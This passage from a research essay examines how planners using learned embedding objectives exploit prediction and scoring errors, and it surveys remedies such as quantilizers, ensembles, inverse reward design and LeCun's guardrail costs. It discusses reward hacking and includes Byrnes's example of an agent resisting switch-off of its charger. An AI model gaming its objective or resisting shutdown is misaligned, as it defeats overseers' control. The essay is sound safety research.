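With frequent replanning and the final goal image as the target, lengthening plans from five steps to thirty raised success from 30% to 47% for the same amount of computation. Success reached 76% when Alrasheed and colleagues kept the five-step plans but replaced the final goal with intermediate images from an expert's recording, each five steps ahead. The expert had already solved the task, and finding such targets without an expert is an open problem.

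### When embedding distance is a poor guide

A score that measured the steps remaining, instead of closeness, could also solve the problem of the cup behind the box. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter in a small study of LeWorldModel, the system of Maes and colleagues. On TwoRoom, a task that resembles Wall, the agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

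The embedding distance was a much bigger problem than the predictor. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% as large as the error from assuming that nothing moves. The embedding distance, however, rose with true distance only up to about 80 units, then leveled off, and fell slightly beyond about 120. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore reduce the embedding distance, which the planner was trying to minimize. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

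The embedding still contained the agent's position, which a linear formula recovered almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$) from images not used to fit it. Singh then changed only the planner's objective. Measuring distance between the recovered positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Replacing that distance with a small network's estimate of how many time steps separate two images raised it to 98%.

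That network estimated straight-line distance less accurately than the recovered positions did, but it took the wall into account. For pairs of positions equally far apart, its distance was about 24% larger when the wall lay between them, while the original embedding distance was about 4% smaller. The same thing happened with a different encoder in the earlier doorway example.

Hu and colleagues explain how an embedding can contain a fact that barely affects its distances. If the $j$-th coordinate of an embedding has variance $\lambda_j$, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, it contributes on average

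$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_j - c_j')^2\big] = 2\lambda_j$$

to the squared distance between two random embeddings. Suppose two of 192 coordinates store the agent's position with variance 0.1 each, and the other 190 store other things with variance 1. Position then accounts for about 0.1% of the squared distance. A formula fitted to recover the position can simply multiply the two small coordinates by a large number, but a planner that uses plain distance can't.

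Larger encoders may not fix the problem by representing more, because extra information that has nothing to do with the task can drown out the information that does. Singh compared two trained models and found worse distances in the one whose embeddings varied along more dimensions, about 68 instead of 19. The models' training also differed in several other ways, so this is only a hint.

Singh's study has clear limits for the question about frozen encoders. It covers one environment, with one training run per model, and the encoder is a small one trained together with the predictor. DINOv2 embeddings seem to be better in this respect. Hu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between embedding distance and differences in the state that matters for the task:

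| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The frozen pretrained encoder does much better on four of the five tasks. This is good evidence for large-scale pretraining, though it doesn't show what happens when a pretrained encoder gets larger. A correlation of 0.46 also leaves plenty of room for error.

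A better planning objective still needs accurate predictions. On a second set of LeWorldModel weights, whose predictor was less accurate, planning with the distance between recovered positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but planning with the time-estimating network reached only 34%. The planner applies the objective to predicted embeddings, which had drifted from the embeddings of real images. Singh also trained the network on predicted embeddings, which made its estimates more accurate, but it still did worse than the linear formula.

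### When more search makes plans worse

CEM always searches for a lower predicted cost, but its plan is only as good as the predictions behind that cost. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by stopping the search after every round and running the current plan in the simulator without replanning. Their planner tried 300 action sequences per round for 30 rounds.

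On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 optimization rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept dropping. The typical failed plan had a very low predicted cost but left the dot on the wrong side of the wall. Tian and colleagues compare such plans to images that fool a classifier, except that the optimizer controls actions instead of pixels.

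They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. For each combination, they took the problems solved in at least one round and counted how many the final plan failed to solve. The final plan failed on 14% to 68% of these problems in seven combinations and on 6% to 8% in four others. With DINO-WM on Push-T and PointMaze, it failed on none. Longer search therefore does harm in some settings but not others, even with the same encoder.

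These percentages make the decline look larger than it is. On Wall, the final plans solved 58 problems, compared with 122 solved in at least one round. But no single round solved more than about 83, so some of the 122 were probably solved by luck. On the cube task with LeWorldModel, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems solved along the way, but overall success fell only from 68% at its peak to 64%.

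The predicted cost did not help identify the bad plans. On Wall problems that the planner had already solved, it was about as good as chance at distinguishing later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. In most failed plans, the predicted final embedding was also as close to the training data as a real image's embedding would be.

Limiting actions to the range seen in training raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%. But it lowered success on the cube task, where only 3% of actions had been outside that range. A sequence of actions within that range can still lead to a wrong prediction.

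On Wall, the failures seem to come from the predictor rather than the encoder. As the plans failed more often, the real cost, computed mostly from the embedding of the image that the simulator actually reached, also rose. The distance to the goal therefore did reflect the bad outcomes, but the predictor had not predicted them.

Tian and colleagues traced most of the Wall failures to a mistake in the released training data. In the images, the dot moves two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored alongside them change by only one. The world model, which also predicts these positions, learned to underestimate the dot's movement by half. The planner exploited this error by choosing overly large actions. After the team fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82% with the same encoder and planner. The faulty data had produced a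 normal validation loss, and replanning had hidden the problem by letting the agent recover. The case shows how search can find a flaw that ordinary tests miss, but sound world models probably fail this way less often than it suggests.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues also repaired the planner without correcting the data. Their round-trip check uses a small network $g$ to estimate the actions that led from one embedding to the next. If a plan contains large actions but the predicted embeddings look like the result of small ones, the plan and the prediction are inconsistent.

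The world models in the study predict one embedding for every block of five actions. Moving right by 1 unit five times leads to the same place as moving right by 5 once and then waiting, so two embeddings can't reveal the individual actions. They can often reveal the sum. The check therefore compares sums and adds the mismatch to the cost:

$$\tilde{c}(a) = c(a) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| g(\hat{z}_{t-1}, \hat{z}_{t}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2$$

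$H$ is the number of blocks in the plan, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$, and $\hat{z}_{t-1}$ and $\hat{z}_t$ are the embeddings before and after that block. The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to outweigh the world model's error in favor of the bad plan. With the check, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. A version designed to recover every individual action reached 64%.

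The table shows how success changed when the planner searched more, without replanning.

| Search | Wall | Wall, with check | Cube | Cube, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sequences, 30 rounds | 39% | 76% | 64% | 79% |
| 900 sequences, 30 rounds | 45% | 78% | 59% | 78% |
| 300 sequences, 60 rounds | 28% | 65% | 64% | 82% |

Tripling the number of sequences per round changed little. Doubling the number of rounds did more harm on Wall, perhaps because each round moves the search further from where it began. Even with the check, the success rate on Wall fell by 11 percentage points when the search ran for 60 rounds, so a longer search may find plans that pass the check and still fail.

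The check is also unnecessary for some planners. It did not significantly help the combinations that had lost few solved problems, and on Push-T with one world model, success fell from 67% to 52%. When the agent could replan, the check raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81% but made almost no difference on Wall. The standard Wall set-up stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans start to get worse.

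### When more search helps

More search helps when the planner hasn't found a good plan but the world model would score one correctly. Jia and colleagues tested for this by using the planner's cost function to score a plan they knew would work. The search failed if this plan had a lower cost than everything the planner tried, and the scoring failed if the planner found a failing plan with an equal or lower cost.

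On a set of Push-T problems that DINO-WM had not seen in training, 29 of 34 failures were search failures. On MetaWorld robot-arm tasks, the failures came from the predictor. The known plan never scored better than the planner's own candidates there, even though the embedding distance ranked a success above a failure in 94% of random pairs when applied to the images that the simulator actually reached. It did so in only 54% of pairs, barely better than chance, when applied to the predicted embeddings of the same outcomes.

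Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger, which brought the real outcomes closer to the goal only where most failures had been search failures. They also lowered the numerical precision of the Push-T world models, which made the predictions worse, and the failures there became scoring failures. On MetaWorld, the best approach was to average 30 recorded action sequences with similar start and end positions, without using the world model to choose between actions. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while choosing with the world model solved at most 87.

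On Wall, the same study found mostly search failures, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues' result. But the two teams used trained weights from different releases, and Tian and colleagues found much smaller losses on Wall with a model from the later release. The tests also measure different things. A planner can abandon a working plan for a bad one even though a third plan would have scored better than both.

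Each round of CEM moves the samples towards plans that scored well, and some of those plans scored well because of prediction errors. The search can therefore drift into regions where the errors are larger. A larger search could then do harm on average, which it would not if the errors were like the random noise in the earlier example.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a drift in a maze task with a frozen world model. The planner adjusted its actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. In the first 10 steps, the real embedding distance to the current target fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling.

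The same predictor could still tell ordinary plans apart. The rank correlation between predicted and real distances was 0.41 across eight recorded action sequences, 0.28 across eight plans from a network trained to propose sensible actions, and −0.03 across eight heavily optimized plans. Picking the best of 100 proposals without further optimization gave a real distance of 20.2, better than gradient search achieved at any length. A world model's measured accuracy on ordinary plans can therefore be a very poor guide to its accuracy on the plans a strong planner produces.

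But a more capable planner doesn't always need to search more. Song and colleagues replaced CEM with the language model Claude Opus 5, which looked at the start and goal images, wrote 30 plans, received their costs, and revised them over three rounds. It solved every Wall problem after scoring 90 plans, while CEM solved 95.8% after scoring 9,000. On a robot reaching task, it succeeded 53% of the time with 80 plans, compared with 41% for CEM with 54,000. It did worse in PointMaze, where it succeeded 31% of the time and CEM 56%. A planner that already has some idea of a sensible plan relies less on the cost, so the number of plans scored is a poor measure of an agent's capability.

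### Better predictors would test the encoder harder

In most of these experiments, the planner could most easily reach a low cost by exploiting an error in the predictor. As predictors improve, $\epsilon$ shrinks and the planner comes closer to minimizing $c_{\text{real}}$, the encoder's distance between real images and the goal. Any scene that the encoder wrongly places near the goal then becomes easier to find and reach.

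The good results for embedding distance so far are weak evidence that it is safe for more capable agents. The 94% figure on MetaWorld comes from outcomes the planner reached while optimizing flawed predictions, so the planner had no reliable way to search for real scenes that fool the encoder. The simulator test by Alrasheed and colleagues removed the prediction errors, but it also replaced the embedding distance with true positions.

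Running the simulator search suggested earlier with encoders of several sizes would fill this gap, if the search were limited to scenes that an agent's actions can produce. None of the studies described here did this. Until someone does, results from world-model planners can't show whether a larger encoder would withstand a planner that predicts well.

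## What could keep an embedding-based objective reliable as agents improve?

Several methods can keep an embedding-based objective useful for stronger agents, but each handles only some of the failures described earlier: omissions, scoring errors and prediction errors. Limits on optimization help with all three as long as the errors are rare. Correcting an omission requires information that the goal or the camera didn't supply. A larger encoder improves some of these methods, but it may make ensembles of encoders less informative.

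### Stopping early and staying close

A designer can stop the search or the training early. The proxy reward usually keeps rising past the best stopping point, so finding that point requires measuring true outcomes over many episodes. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 300 episodes at each stopping point. Under Goldilocks' Law, some amount of optimization helps, but the law doesn't specify how much. The budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend depends on the number of human comparisons, and a plain CLIP reward uses none.

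A KL penalty discourages the agent from moving far from a starting policy $\pi_0$. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use an objective of this form to explain why their method for training robots works. For an agent that chooses among whole plans, the best policy follows the formula that Luo and colleagues used for the cabinet drawers, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. If all scores lie in a range of width $w$, no plan can become more than $e^{w/\beta}$ times as likely as it was.

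Bounded similarity scores can limit how much more likely any plan becomes. If scores run from 0.1 to 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1, no plan becomes more than about 20 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million accident stays below about one in 50,000. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is over three million, which is too large to protect against such an accident. An agent that collects the score at each of 100 steps has a total score with a range 100 times as wide, so it needs a $\beta$ 100 times as large for the same protection.

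### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit. A quantilizer ranks the plans in a trusted distribution $\gamma$ by proxy reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. The trusted distribution might contain the plans a person would make, weighted by how likely the person is to make them. MIRI's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015) summarizes the main guarantee. If $c$ is the harm a plan does, and is never negative, then

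$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

If $q = 0.01$, keeping only the top 1% makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before. Even if every harmful plan is in that 1%, expected harm rises by at most a factor of 100, no matter how wrong the scores are.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which one state in a million fools the encoder and has a true value of −100. Across all other states, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.80.

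| Fraction $q$ | Chance of picking a fooling state | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | −6.8 |

These values are close to those for best-of-N with $N = 1/q$. Best-of-N also can't make any state more than $N$ times as likely, so a planner that draws $N$ plans from a trusted distribution and takes the best has the same guarantee. The designer has to avoid repeated refocusing, as in the cross-entropy method. If each of ten rounds kept the top tenth, the result would be a quantilizer with $q$ equal to one in ten billion, and the guarantee would be useless. The planners described earlier also start from random actions, which nobody has certified as safe.

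A quantilizer is also stricter than a limit on KL divergence. With $q = 0.01$, its divergence from the trusted distribution is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and it picks a one-in-a-million accident at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could pick that accident 38% of the time, because KL divergence averages over all outcomes and a policy can use up the whole limit on one of them. Fixing a limit and letting $\beta$ adjust therefore gives much less protection against rare disasters than fixing $\beta$.

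The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many choices, such as a robot that replans at every step. Suppose an accident requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a trusted probability of 1%, so it happens once in a million tries. Quantilizing each choice with $q = 0.1$ can raise the probability of each to 10%, and the accident's probability to one in a thousand. Harm then grows by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the robot can no longer react to surprises.

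Quantilizers also do little to prevent common errors. Before Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm on Robometer's scores, it opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts. With $q = 0.1$, the guarantee allows up to ten times that rate, or 140%, so it sets no limit. A quantilizer is also bad at tasks that the trusted distribution almost never accomplishes, so it loses some of the benefit of a stronger agent. MIRI acknowledges that the approach reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems.

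A larger encoder helps here. If it makes fooling states 100 times rarer in the trusted distribution, the designer can make $q$ 100 times smaller without adding risk. In the example above, that raises the best expected value in the table from 2.6 to about 3.5.

### Penalizing disagreement

An ensemble scores each state with several networks and lowers the score where they disagree. A simple version uses $\mu(s) - k\,\sigma(s)$, where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation across networks. Suppose five encoders give a kneeling robot 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a slumped robot 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At $k = 2$, kneeling scores 0.28 and slumping 0.25, so the agent kneels. But if all five encoders overrate slumping by about the same amount and its standard deviation is also 0.01, slumping scores 0.33 and the agent slumps instead.

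Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports that a penalty of this kind cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. The penalty combined disagreement among networks that estimate long-run reward with disagreement among simulated human annotators. The method relies on the assumption that a reward's expected error is no larger than some increasing function of this combined disagreement, which would mean that large errors can occur only where the networks or annotators disagree. The networks all learn from the same reward signal, so they can agree on the wrong value if that signal consistently overrates some state. Only disagreement among the annotators could then reveal the mistake.

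The benefit of combining encoders depends on how many errors they share. If each of two encoders is fooled by one state in a million, and their errors are independent, only one state in a trillion fools both. If they share half of the states that fool them, one in two million fools both, so adding the second encoder only halves the risk.

Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that reward models share important errors. RoboReward and Robometer both led a robot to the wrong drawer, and training on the LIV encoder also made wrong-object failures more common in some runs. Two encoders placed positions on opposite sides of a wall too close together. Shared errors are a particular concern for large encoders if the platonic representation hypothesis is right, because networks that converge on one representation may also share its mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how often large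 encoders agree on the states that an optimizer finds, so the value of an ensemble of encoders is uncertain. An ensemble can't make up for information missing from the images, since identical images still get identical scores.

Ensembles also require a lot of compute for planners, because each encoder needs its own predictor. Training several predictors on one encoder takes less compute, and disagreement among them can reveal prediction errors. This would probably not have caught the fault in the Wall data, which would have caused the same errors in every predictor, so a planner would still need something like the round-trip check.

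In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun suggests that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. He is thinking of curiosity, in which a system tries an action because its outcome is uncertain, then corrects its model. A cautious planner would use the same estimate to avoid that action. An agent could reasonably try uncertain actions in a simulator and avoid them near people.

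### Updating the objective on states the agent reaches

Whenever the agent improves, it reaches new states that a fixed objective must score. The designer can instead let the agent act, ask people to judge the states it reached, retrain the objective on those judgments, and repeat.

Guo and colleagues did something close to this with a real robot arm on five kinds of task, such as opening a book and scooping snacks into a bowl. They labelled each of the robot's attempts a success or a failure, and used the attempts to correct a world model that had learned mostly from successful demonstrations and therefore predicted success too often. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on the labels, because it had not been accurate enough without them. They then trained the robot's policy inside the corrected world model and repeated the cycle.

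Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and 11.6 of those points came from the imagined practice. These figures don't isolate the effect of updating the reward. The team fine-tuned the reward model only in the first round, so in later rounds the policy was again optimizing a fixed reward.

Updating the objective with feedback on states the agent has reached weakens the theoretical case against embedding-based objectives. Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy contains no information about the agent's environment beyond what the true reward reveals, and this feedback adds such information. In their example with a million groups of outcomes, a designer who sees which group is attainable needs to get the proxy right only for that group.

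But feedback comes only after the agent has acted, so if the agent breaks something irreplaceable on its first attempt, the label helps only the next agent. People can also misjudge what they see, as in the robot-hand case, so updating can't correct an omission unless the judges have a better view than the encoder. New labels may also be needed each time the agent improves.

A low-compute version for embeddings would keep the encoder frozen and train only a small scoring layer on top of it. A larger encoder should help, because the layer can only reweight information already in the embedding. But the layer may also need more labels, since a longer embedding gives it more numbers to weight.

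### Treating the proxy as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers usually test a reward in a few training scenarios. The reward is therefore good evidence about what they want in those scenarios and weak evidence elsewhere. Their agent treats the proxy $\hat R$ as an observation and infers a probability distribution over possible true rewards $R$. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption: designers tend to choose proxies that lead to truly good behavior in the training environment. One way to write this is

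$$P(\hat R \mid R) \propto e^{\kappa\, U(R, \hat R)}$$

where $U(R,\hat R)$ is the value, according to $R$, of the behavior that $\hat R$ produces in training, and $\kappa$ measures how good the designer is at choosing.

Suppose a designer tested the sentence "a robot putting the cup on the shelf" in rooms without vases. It would have worked equally well there whether or not the owner cares about vases, so the designer's choice of sentence doesn't show which kind of owner the robot has. The robot then enters a room where the fast route breaks a vase. That route is worth 10 to an owner who doesn't mind and −40 to one who does, while a slow route is worth 8 to both. If the two kinds of owner are equally likely, the fast route averages −15, so the robot should take the slow one. If the test rooms had contained vases and the designer had kept the sentence after watching the robot break them,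 it would be more likely that the owner doesn't mind.

Instead of averaging over the possible rewards, a policy can prefer states where those rewards have low variance, or it can maximize the worst-case reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes both approaches.

The method addresses omissions directly, which few other remedies do, but someone must have included a candidate reward in which vases matter. A larger encoder may make this easier by representing more features that a reward could depend on. The inference also takes a lot of computation, since it requires working out what behavior each possible proxy would have produced in training. A very cautious agent may also refuse to do anything new. For CLIP rewards, the argument covers only the designer's choices, such as the goal sentence and the camera position, and not CLIP's weights, which nobody chose by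 watching a robot.

### Checking outcomes with a separate signal

A designer can also measure outcomes and keep those measurements out of the agent's reward. For the cabinet, a contact switch on each drawer would show which one had opened. This kind of check can reveal all three kinds of failure because it measures what actually happened and can use information that the camera lacks. It requires an extra sensor or some human time, and it detects harm but doesn't prevent it.

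A check on an agent has to stay outside the search that produces the agent. Suppose a check catches 99% of bad agents, and the designer adjusts the training and starts again whenever it catches one. If every new agent is also bad, the chance that at least one of the first 100 passes is about 63%. Restarting until an agent passes makes the check part of the objective. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun describes intelligent problem-solving as a search by one component for an output that another component accepts. The second component isn't an independent check, because the search is for outputs that satisfy it.

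A larger encoder can be an easy extra check on a smaller one, but it can't detect anything the camera didn't capture and may make the same errors. An encoder trained on different data, together with a second camera, would be better.

### LeCun's planner with built-in costs

These remedies are easier to apply when the objective is a separate part of the agent. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes such an agent, in which a cost module rates the states that a world model predicts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of this module. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, can't learn, and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in rule. The critic learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

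LeCun has kept to this design. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes a 2025 post in which he called for AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simple ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives an example of a simple one, which is not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

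LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, applies a task cost to the final predicted state and guardrail costs to the states along the way. In symbols, a plan $a$ might cost

$$C(a) = T(\hat z_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{k} w_k\, G_k(\hat z_t)$$

where $T$ is the task cost, each $G_k$ is a guardrail with weight $w_k$, and $\hat z_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$. The slides present Zhou and colleagues' DINO-WM as an example of planning with a world model. Guardrails would fill a real gap in that system, whose cost covers only the final embedding.

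However, the guardrails are still part of what the planner optimizes. A rule about nearby people needs a recognizer to detect them in predicted states, and the recognizer can make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of a planner's 8,000 candidate plans are shortcuts that pass too close to a person, and the guardrail misses 1% of them. About ten dangerous shortcuts then appear safe, and the planner will choose one of them if shortcuts score best on the task. Limits on force or speed are less exposed to this problem because a sensor or motor controller can enforce them directly.

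### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that the proposal leaves out the hard part, which is specifying the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper describes this cost in only a few sentences and suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent with a drive to avoid running out of power, for example, has a reason to stop people from switching off its charger.

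The paper also suggests drives for empathy and social contact. Byrnes considers how someone could build them. People could label video frames for whether nearby humans seem happy or in pain, a network could learn to predict the labels, and the designer could freeze that network inside the cost module. This would closely resemble an embedding-based objective. The agent might then discover that videos with certain odd textures get extremely good scores, and spend its time making them. Byrnes adds that the critic can fail in the same way, since it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its experience. In both cases, searching for better scores leads the agent to the errors.

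His later essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives a shorter example. A penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying if the reward function responds only to lies that it detects. Likewise, a guardrail against breaking vases punishes only the breakage that the system recognizes.

Commenters on the 2023 essay replied that the cost module would read the world model's internal representation instead of raw pixels, and that training on large amounts of video could supply much of the necessary knowledge. Byrnes answered that he had already assumed good pretraining and that the difficulty lies elsewhere. Someone also noticed that the internal representation changes as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost that reads it is supposed to stay fixed. A frozen encoder avoids this conflict, but then the objective can't benefit from anything the agent learns.

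The objection is strongest for empathy and submission to humans, which nobody knows how to write as a cost. It doesn't show that a robot in a fenced-off workspace needs either. LeCun would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't lead to the predicted outcome. That would correct many prediction errors, but not omissions or scoring errors in the intrinsic cost.

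### What a separate objective makes possible

A separate objective is useful even if the first version is wrong. A designer can test it without running the planner, by scoring recorded scenes and looking for bad ones that score well. The designer can also replace the objective and keep the world model, as Singh did on TwoRoom. An agent whose goals are spread through one large network has no separate objective to test or replace.

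In *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter thinks a separate hard-wired cost module would make such an agent much easier to interpret, but considers the choice of costs a big open question. Byrnes agrees that separation matters. He argues that even if the world model and the value function are both uninterpretable, researchers know where each one is, what it does and how it learns, so they can intervene in ways that would otherwise be impossible. Another commenter doubts that the division would hold, because information about values and plans can leak into the world model during training.

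Planners like DINO-WM don't fully separate the objective from the world model, because the same encoder supplies both the model's states and the distance to the goal. Anything the encoder leaves out is missing from both. To make the objective freely replaceable, a designer could train a small network to estimate physical facts, such as positions and contacts, from predicted embeddings, and define the objective in terms of those facts. Larger encoders would probably make more facts available, but people would still have to decide which ones matter.

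### Testing a claimed safe range

A designer might claim that an objective is safe for agents that score up to 10,000 plans. An experiment could test this by varying both encoder size and search budget, and measuring the true outcome for every combination.

The encoders should come from one family and have the same training data, so that they differ mainly in size. Four encoder sizes and four search budgets (100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 plans) give 16 combinations. Each combination should be run twice, once with random sampling and once with a directed search such as the cross-entropy method. At first, the simulator should carry out every candidate plan and render the result, which removes prediction errors. The simulator records contacts, damage and object positions as the true outcome, and people who don't know the scores judge the scenes that the searches choose.

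The number of tasks determines how small a failure rate the experiment can rule out. If none of $n$ independent tasks ends badly, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 300 tasks, and ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000. With 300 tasks, random search needs 30 million simulated plans, because all four encoders can score the same plans and the smaller budgets can use subsets of them. Directed search needs about 120 million, because each encoder leads the search to different plans and so needs its own set.

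The table shows invented failure rates for directed search.

| Encoder | 100 plans | 1,000 plans | 10,000 plans | 100,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2% | 9% | 31% | 58% |
| Second | 1% | 3% | 12% | 34% |
| Third | 0% | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| Largest | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% |

With these results, larger encoders would clearly be safer at every budget. A designer who accepts failure rates of up to 1% could use the largest encoder with 10,000 plans but the second-smallest with only 100, so two increases in encoder size would allow a hundredfold increase in search. If the failure rates had instead converged at 100,000 plans, size would have helped only against weak search. The researchers should also measure each encoder's accuracy on ordinary scenes to see whether that accuracy predicts the number of plans at which failures begin.

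A second round of experiments could replace the simulator's predictions with a learned world model, retrained for each encoder, to show how much prediction errors shrink the safe range. Researchers could then add adversarially fine-tuned encoders, quantilizers and ensembles to the comparison, using the same tasks. For every failure, they should record whether a good outcome would have produced the same image, because changing the encoder could not fix those cases.

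The measured range would apply only to the tasks and search methods tested. Pan and colleagues saw sudden failures when agents grew, so a flat row up to 100,000 plans would be weak evidence about results at a million. Planners also differ in how much they gain from each plan they score, so a new kind of planner would need its own test, even at a budget that was safe for the old one.
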